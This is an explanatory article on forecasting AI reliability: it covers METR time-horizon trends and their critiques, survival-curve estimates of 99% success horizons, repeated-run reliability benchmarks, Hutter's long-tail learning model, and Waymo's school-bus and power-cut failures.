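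A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 fitted four curves for the growth of ability over time to METR's data from 2023 to the end of 2025. It used a model from educational testing in which each task has its own difficulty. One curve corresponds to steady exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic and a power law both bend upwards, and one levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three all do.

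Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that the exponential and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis's author then refitted all four curves to the full data, and the differences in fit remained small. The author also doubted that the oldest models should count for much, since the trend visibly changed pace after them. So Kwa's point narrows the choice slightly, and only for forecasters who think GPT-2 and GPT-3 are informative about today's systems.

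Forecasts also depend on how sharply the trend bends upward. Arguably, a system as capable as a person at everything would have an infinite horizon, which would mean that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but the data hardly show how much faster. METR's note cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which changing the single parameter for this bend can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

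Since the fit can't establish the curve's shape, forecasters also argue about causes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to the January figures, attributes much of the pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. The post therefore predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, though METR had changed its tasks again in the meantime.

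Progress might also speed up if AI systems help to build their successors. In early November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises. Since October 2025, the company's index of model capability has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who instead find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration. If they are right, it will last only as long as spending keeps growing that fast.

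Predictions of faster progress have also been premature before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon less than half as long. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so a forecast based on those arguments would have been wrong about the date, but not by much.

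### How the choice of tasks bends the line

METR's tasks must have a clear goal and an answer that software can mark. Developers train models on this kind of task, because reinforcement learning needs automatic marking too. According to METR's note, its staff would therefore have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overstating real-world performance. They also mostly write tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two, which may favour the kinds of work where progress is already likely.

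*How to game the METR plot* observes that METR's early task set had only a handful of two-to-four-hour problems, many of them cybersecurity contests, and that METR had published descriptions of them. A developer that trained heavily on such contests could raise its model's measured time horizon without making the model much better at other work. This shows that the measure was vulnerable, but not that anyone exploited it. When Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the public research-engineering problems, METR asked Anthropic about it, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

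Curve fitting also starts to affect the estimates as systems approach the end of a task set. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter. When METR treated the model as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Noise in the task lengths also inflates the horizon. Researchers' estimates of those lengths are often off by a factor of two or three, and the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones they overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

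The largest gap is between tidy tasks and messy ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR had acknowledged: its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require economising on a limited resource, and seldom penalise mistakes. He concludes that the measure is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if AI improves at the same rate on messy work as on tidy work and merely lags behind, because a forecaster could then allow for the lag. If AI improves more slowly on messy work, the trend line gives dates that are too early, and the error grows the further ahead one forecasts.

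METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Its November assessment added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

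Records of real work suggest how large the gap is. The Russian technology site iXBT reports OpenAI's latest internal figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR's formula would predict success on more than 80% of three-hour tasks for a system with a one-week horizon and the slope of Opus 4.6. The agents' completion rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

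Some of this gap comes from different ways of measuring time. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task. A specialist who knows the codebase may be far faster, so three hours of an OpenAI researcher's work could correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap. At the stricter 80% success standard, it puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark trends imply. It also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends predict. Slower growth would be the more serious problem for a forecaster because it changes the slope of the trend. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they moved on to harder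 ones, the records understate the progress.

### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, to see whether the trend holds outside software. The data for many of these benchmarks were less robust. Horizons grew exponentially in other domains too, but from very different levels. They were close to those for software in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where a system has to look at a screen and click on things, partly because the models' vision was poor. METR also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

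A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind. If the computer-use horizon doubled every 131 days, the middle rate, it would reach any given length about two to two and a half years after the software horizon did. A forecaster who applied the software trend to a job done by clicking through old office programs would therefore be years too early, even with the right slope. The lag could also shrink quickly if developers fixed the models' poor visual perception, which seems to account for much of it.

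In some work, human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's note does not explain why. The LessWrong reanalysis found that difficulty varied widely even among METR's own tasks of similar length. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as difficult for the models as a typical task nearly five times as long.

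Task length is of little help for refund decisions. An employee decides a case in minutes, so the task was already well within the leading models' horizons by 2025, and further doublings of those horizons don't show when the error rate will fall from 10% to 2.2%. The shop would learn more by tracking the system's error rate on its own refund requests from version to version and extrapolating that trend.

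## From succeeding half the time to succeeding 99 times in 100

To predict when people can leave a task to an AI system, forecasters need to know the length of task it completes perhaps 98% or 99% of the time, not just its 50% time horizon. Nobody has measured that length for a leading model, so forecasters calculate it from the 50% horizon by assuming how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, reasonable assumptions give 99% horizons from 20 seconds to ten minutes.

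### A constant chance of failing

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord used a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. A *survival curve*, S(t), gives the chance of reaching time t without failing. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. Ord assumed an AI agent's hazard rate stays the same throughout a task. He measured progress through the task by the minutes a skilled person would need, since the agent usually works much faster.

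A constant hazard works like radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through 12 hours' worth of work has a 25% chance of getting through 24 hours' worth and a 71% chance of getting through six. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives:

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

When q is 0.99, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about 1/70 of it. For example, an agent that completes each ten-minute piece of work 99% of the time will complete 69 pieces in a row, or nearly 12 hours' work, about half the time.

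This model fits best when a task is a chain of steps and any failed step ruins the whole task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does the same 69-step calculation but treats it only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error, and one error can make the next more likely. It cites data on a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

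Ord also estimated that, with METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 90% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. This assumes that progress lengthens the horizons at every success rate by the same factor. He pointed out that METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace (every 212 and 213 days), but this is weaker support than it looks, because METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve.

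### Hazard rates that fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution. It has an extra parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. If the shape is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that the shape was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and had hardly changed as models improved over the years. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, it was about 0.37.

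Ord changed his mind in that post, which he published in February 2026, because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

A lower shape parameter raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Suppose a person with a shape of 0.37 and an AI agent with a shape of 0.6 both have a 12-hour horizon, meaning each succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks. On one-hour tasks, the agent would succeed 86% of the time and the person 76%. On 48-hour tasks, the agent would succeed 20% of the time and the person 31%.

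The human figure may not describe individuals well, though. Ord noticed in 2025 that people's success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (His paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the gap.) Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. But he also pointed out that the curve pools people of different ability, which flattens it even if each person has a constant hazard. A 12-hour horizon and a shape parameter of 0.37 would mean that people reach 99% success only on tasks of under half a second, which is a good reason not to trust these curves far from the 50% point.

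### Four answers for a 12-hour horizon

METR's curve, the log-logistic from the previous section, is another candidate. Its slope differs between models. METR's estimated time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 1, while its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply roughly 0.6. The table applies each curve to a system with a 12-hour 50% horizon.

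| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings between 50% and 99% horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 6 |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 3 hours | 80 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 10 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 71 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 seconds | 11 |

The longest and shortest horizon estimates differ about threefold at 80% reliability but thirtyfold at 99%. For short tasks, the error rate under each of these curves is roughly proportional to task length raised to the power of the curve's shape or slope parameter. Requiring a tenfold lower error rate divides the horizon by 10 if this parameter is 1 and by 46 if it is 0.6. The parameter's value matters more than the choice between a Weibull and a log-logistic curve.

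At 131 days per doubling, the middle rate from the previous section, the lag is 2.2 years with a constant hazard and 3.7 years with the Weibull curve. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a system would succeed on 99% of 12-hour tasks by spring 2028 with a constant hazard and by autumn 2029 with the Weibull curve.

The curves can also give different answers about whether a task still needs people today. Suppose a task takes a person five minutes and, as in the refund shop, dropping the human check is worthwhile only if the error rate is below 2.2%. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard predicts an error rate of 0.5%, and the log-logistic curve with slope 1 predicts 0.7%, so the check could be dropped. The Weibull curve predicts 3.5% and the flatter log-logistic curve predicts 4.8%, both too high to drop it.

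In the table, the Weibull curve and the log-logistic with slope 1 give 99% horizons that differ about twelvefold. According to Ord, the two curves Hamilton fitted differed about twentyfold, with the Weibull giving the shorter horizon. The log-logistic fitted the data only slightly better. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the fit, but he concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

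### Whether agents really become safer as they go

A falling hazard curve does not show that an agent's hazard falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant 50% chance that the agent fails in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant 10% chance. The agent would succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Treated as a single survival curve, those figures give a hazard that falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, entirely because the curve mixes the two kinds of task.

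Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that every curve in the table could come from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from task to task, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. If the hazard is constant, doing a one-hour task twice exposes an agent to as much risk as doing a two-hour task once, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that one long run does. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a new run, so two short runs should both succeed less often than one long run succeeds. If the hazard rises, they should both succeed more often.

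When Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, none of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard for any model. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data and nine of the ten leading models in the newer data, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. Zhao also cites a preprint that looked at four runs instead of two. The 50% horizon for succeeding on all four was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. This also suggests a rising hazard, though it comes from the same METR data.

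The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm. Long tasks might instead be disproportionately difficult from the start. Settling this would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured reliability step by step and found that failure becomes increasingly likely at each step as a run continues. It advises companies to plan for lower reliability than a constant success rate per step would predict.

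None of this changes the table, which depends only on how often a system succeeds at each task length. But if the failures are concentrated in recognisable kinds of task, people can keep doing those themselves, and the system will be more reliable on the rest than its 99% horizon suggests.

### Typical tasks and random ones

Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" could mean that the system succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks drawn at random.

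Suppose a system has an 80% success rate on typical tasks of some length. A third of the tasks of that length are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a fifth as long. On a log-logistic curve with slope 1, the system succeeds on 44% of the hard tasks and 95% of the easy ones. Its average across all three groups is 73%, because the hard tasks lower it by more than the easy ones raise it. When the success rate on typical tasks is 50%, the two effects cancel out and both definitions give the same horizon.

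In the Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong described in the previous section, the 80% horizon varied about tenfold or more depending on its definition. For the newest model on its chart, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was around 110 minutes for typical tasks and five minutes for random ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

The reanalysis had described METR's method as measuring success on typical tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that it comes closer to measuring success on random tasks, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including unusually hard ones. The reanalysis's author withdrew the statement but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the reanalysis that random tasks are the right standard, but for recent AI models, his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as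 long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in researchers' guesses of task length as real differences in difficulty. He calculated his own horizons using only tasks that people had timed.

The random-task figure is the relevant one for a shop that has to decide whatever requests come in. For one recent model, careful statisticians using much the same data have produced estimates of five minutes and of well over an hour. Those estimates are for an 80% success rate, where the data are far better than at 99%.

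### Why nobody can fit a 99% horizon yet

METR says its data can't support 99% horizons. Measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A system with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of the 300, and if the tasks were too alike, they might not include the kind the system fails at in real use. Six bands would need 1,800 tasks, and METR's January 2026 suite had 228.

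The share of broken or wrongly marked tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. This standard is hard to meet, given how many faulty questions and labels Vendrow and colleagues found in well-known benchmarks.

METR's curve also has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve may become flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but has too few tasks to fit many more parameters for each model.

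Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, partly got round this by fitting one flexible curve to 26 models at once, assuming that task difficulty rises with human completion time in the same way for all of them. Their curve predicted results left out of the fitting better than the usual straight line did. It is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. They conclude that extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

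Both of the longer 99% horizons in the table, seven and ten minutes, lie in this flat stretch. If a system's success rate is nearly the same on two-minute tasks as on 30-minute tasks, a tiny error in measuring that rate can move its 99% horizon from one end of the stretch to the other. The horizons are also uncertain because experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks.

### Measuring reliability by repetition

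Instead of extrapolating, a developer can run the system many times on a particular task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, including refunds.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

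| Group | What the metrics compare or count | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and cost across identical runs | Outcomes still vary a good deal between runs |
| Robustness | Success after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models handle the first two well, but rewording still causes failures |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and a score combining them | Calibration is better, but discrimination has improved only in customer service |
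| Safety | Rule violations and their severity | Violations are rarer, and a few are still serious |

*Discrimination* is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A shop that wants to send doubtful refund requests to staff couldn't use that agent's confidence to choose which ones to send.

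The agents' difficulty with rewording is surprising, since most coped well when tools failed. In one of the paper's illustrations, a travel agent program books the right flight when a customer asks to leave on "Friday morning" but the wrong one when the customer writes "Friday AM". A test with one fixed wording per task would miss such failures.

Overall reliability may have improved so little in 24 months partly because of how the team built the overall score. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left those metrics little room to rise. This doesn't explain the weak progress on consistency. The team corrected its outcome-consistency calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier version.

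The paper lists other limits. The team tested only one agent program per benchmark, and a different one might have made the same model more or less reliable. A language model judged the rule violations, and it can make mistakes. The researchers also turned off the randomness in the models' answers where possible. Developers may need some of that randomness for the best accuracy, so the study may overstate how consistent such agents would be in use.

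### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy, even though more capable systems may become reliable anyway. They accept that a system with perfect accuracy wouldn't need the separate measurement, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two systems with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

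In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same overall success rates, 58.9% and 59.4%. But Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks, while Gemini did so on only 42.5%. Someone choosing by average score would therefore have picked the less consistent model.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives the objection more support. It ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that require long sequences of calls to other software. For the leading models, the share of tasks solved on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average success rate. For two smaller models, the gap was 14.6 and 26.3 points. On this kind of work, the stronger models rarely failed at random, and their failures were largely on tasks they never solved.

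By contrast, the Princeton team found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. At least some of this apparent conflict arises because their formula gives full marks to a model that fails the same task every time, while *APIFlow-Bench* counts only repeated success. Repeated success is the more useful measure for deciding when people can leave a task.

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time grows with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but it would succeed on all 20 runs for only an estimated 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.31%, but second on succeeding every time, at 46.89%. An agent with a 58.31% chance of success on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so GPT-6 Astra's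 successes were concentrated in tasks it could do reliably.

Which system is better depends on whether anyone checks the output. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra fully solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can run several attempts and test each one would do better with Opus 5.5, while Astra is the better starting point for unsupervised automation. Even so, five successes in a row are weak evidence of a 99% success rate, because a system with a 90% success rate would achieve them more often than not.

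## Why the last errors are the slowest to remove

A refund system makes most of its early mistakes on requests that come in every day, such as one about a parcel that arrived broken. The shop soon has thousands of these examples to train the system on. The later mistakes are on the long tail of requests that the shop has hardly ever received, such as one from the executor of a customer who has died.

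### A model of the long tail

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, describes a deliberately simple model of how a long tail slows progress. Cases come in infinitely many kinds. The system always gets a kind right once it has met an example of it, and always gets a new kind wrong. Its error rate after n examples is therefore the chance that the next case is of a kind it hasn't met:

error rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

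Here pᵢ is the probability of the ith most common kind, and (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that it never appears in n examples.

The error rate depends on how quickly the kinds get rarer. In Hutter's main case, pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+a), and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The result follows in three steps:

1. After n examples, the system has probably met most of the kinds with a probability above 1/n, and few of the much rarer ones.
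2. Setting i^−(1+a) equal to 1/n puts the boundary between them at about rank n^(1/(1+a)).
3. The kinds beyond rank r make up a share of all cases roughly proportional to r^−a. Putting the boundary rank in place of r gives an error rate that falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, suppose the most common kind of refund request makes up 1/2 of all requests, the second most common 1/6, the third 1/12, and the ith 1/(i(i+1)). The kinds after the ninth then make up 10% of requests, and those after the 99th make up 1%.

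| Error rate | Kinds the system must know | How often the rarest of them occurs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 request in 90 | 80 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 9,900 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 in 999,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 1 in 100 million | 80 million |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, requires the system to handle ten times as many kinds of cases. The rarest of these is a hundred times rarer than the rarest kind it had to handle before, so the system needs a hundred times as many examples. Reaching 90% takes only 80 examples, which is why early gains can be so fast.

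If the amount of data grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years. Quadrupling the data halves the error rate, so the refund system's error rate would halve every year, as in one of the trends extrapolated earlier. The model therefore supports extending the trend in the logarithm of the error rate, but only while the data keeps growing by the same factor each year. If requests instead arrive at a steady rate and the shop takes a year to reach a 1% error rate, it will take another 99 years to reach 0.1%.

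The wait also depends heavily on the tail:

| a | Error rate falls as | Data needed for another nine | Wait if data grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much | 5 years |
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times | 2.5 years |
| very large | n^(−1) | 10 times | 1.7 years |

Hutter notes that experiments on large neural networks had found exponents smaller than 1/2. Those experiments mostly measured test loss (a score for how far off a model's predictions are) rather than the share of cases the model gets wrong. If error rates behave the same way, each tenfold cut in errors takes more than a hundred times as much data.

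Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, although he thinks it captures a real reason for the pattern. In real data, the tail of rare cases is also finite. When he applied the model to the words of a book, the power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the error rate later fell faster than predicted because the book contained a limited number of different words. Some errors remain however many examples the system sees. If two careful employees would decide the same request differently, the system can't agree with both.

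### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work seems to contradict this model, in which every nine takes a hundred times as much data as the one before. The two agree if "work" means years of effort by a team whose data and computing power multiply every year. Taken literally, his claim fits a task with no long tail. If all requests fell into 1,000 equally common kinds, every 2,300 additional examples would cut the error rate tenfold.

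His only evidence is his recollection to Patel that Tesla gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there. He gave no error rates and didn't say whether he was counting errors per mile, per drive or per decision. His figures imply 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, faster than the model predicts if a = 1 and data grows fourfold a year. Either Tesla's data grew six- to sixteenfold a year or the tail was thinner, with a of at least 2, but his recollection is too vague to tell which.

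He said the work consists of fixing the many "pockets of behavior that need patching" that appear once a product is used in the real world. This fits the model well, since each remaining pocket tends to be rarer than the ones the team has already fixed.

### Four sources of late errors

Rare situations are only one source of late errors. In May 2026, for example, Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo issued a recall because its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

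Common complications can also occur in rare combinations. Suppose refund requests have 20 possible complications, such as a gift voucher or a foreign currency, and each occurs independently in one request in ten. The system will encounter each complication often. But 13% of requests will have at least four of them, and any particular set of four will occur together in only one request in 10,000.

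Changes after training are another source of errors. If 2% of next year's requests involve a product, policy or scam that didn't exist when the shop trained the system, and the system gets them all wrong, no amount of older data can bring its error rate below 2%. That is nearly all of the 2.2% the shop can tolerate without a check.

Finally, many systems can fail at once for the same reason. If each of 1,000 driverless cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten will need it at any moment, and very rarely more than 20. If a single event then makes half of them need help for four hours a year, the annual average rises by only about 0.02 percentage points, but during those hours 500 cars are waiting for staff who normally deal with ten.

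Waymo says its cars make the roads safer, but it had three well-documented episodes of trouble between September 2025 and May 2026. Rare driving situations explain surprisingly little of that trouble.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. These encounters are common, and Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of them a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

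Waymo described the fault in its recall report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that stopped a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The error came from an old feature and a new one working badly together in a situation the cars met routinely.

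In practice, an update that removes some errors can introduce others, so the error rate on a familiar kind of case can rise. This can't happen in Hutter's model, because its system never forgets what it has learnt.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault over about seven weeks, and of no collisions. If "thousands" of encounters means at least 2,000 a week, that is fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. The true failure rate was probably higher, because not every failure drew a citation, including the first known case. The system may have had two or three nines of reliability at this task, but that wasn't nearly enough for the people whose children were crossing the road. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*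 (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked the company to keep its cars off the road during common pick-up and drop-off times. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

Waymo could have foreseen that its cars would meet school buses. It was harder to predict that the two features would conflict, but replaying recorded school-bus stops through the new release might well have exposed the problem.

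The November update stopped the cars from putting the flow of traffic ahead of waiting for the bus and changed their behaviour around school buses in other ways, but the violations continued. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the school district in December to go over data on different light patterns and conditions.

One later violation had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car followed that answer and drove past the bus.

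Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo also says that human drivers in Austin used to commit over 10,000 such violations a year, so the human baseline is poor. But these totals don't show whether Waymo's vehicles or human drivers have the lower error rate, because the number of stopped buses each group encountered is unknown.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) relays Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. Both could be true if the later incidents happened mostly in the winter, or if some drew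 no citation.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software already treated a dark junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote workers a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

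A backlog like this grows quickly, even if remote staff keep up comfortably on every ordinary day. If they can answer 600 requests an hour and 1,000 arrive each hour, then after two hours 800 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait 80 minutes.

As a result, workers had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

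Dark traffic lights "should be a routine problem for self-driving cars", according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road. A federal advisory committee had also recommended emergency planning in late 2024. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts, but the company had designed them for its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. It could therefore have foreseen the problem by asking what would happen if every car in a district needed help at the same time.

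Afterwards, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. In March it told the city's supervisors that it had also trained more staff for its emergency hotline and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It wouldn't tell them how many cars it had per remote operator, which largely determines how big an emergency the service can cope with.

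The refund shop could have the same problem if its system passed doubtful requests to staff. This may work well at 300 requests a day. But if a faulty product brings in thousands of unfamiliar requests in one morning, the shop must either keep customers waiting or let the system decide cases it would normally hand over.

### Freeway construction zones

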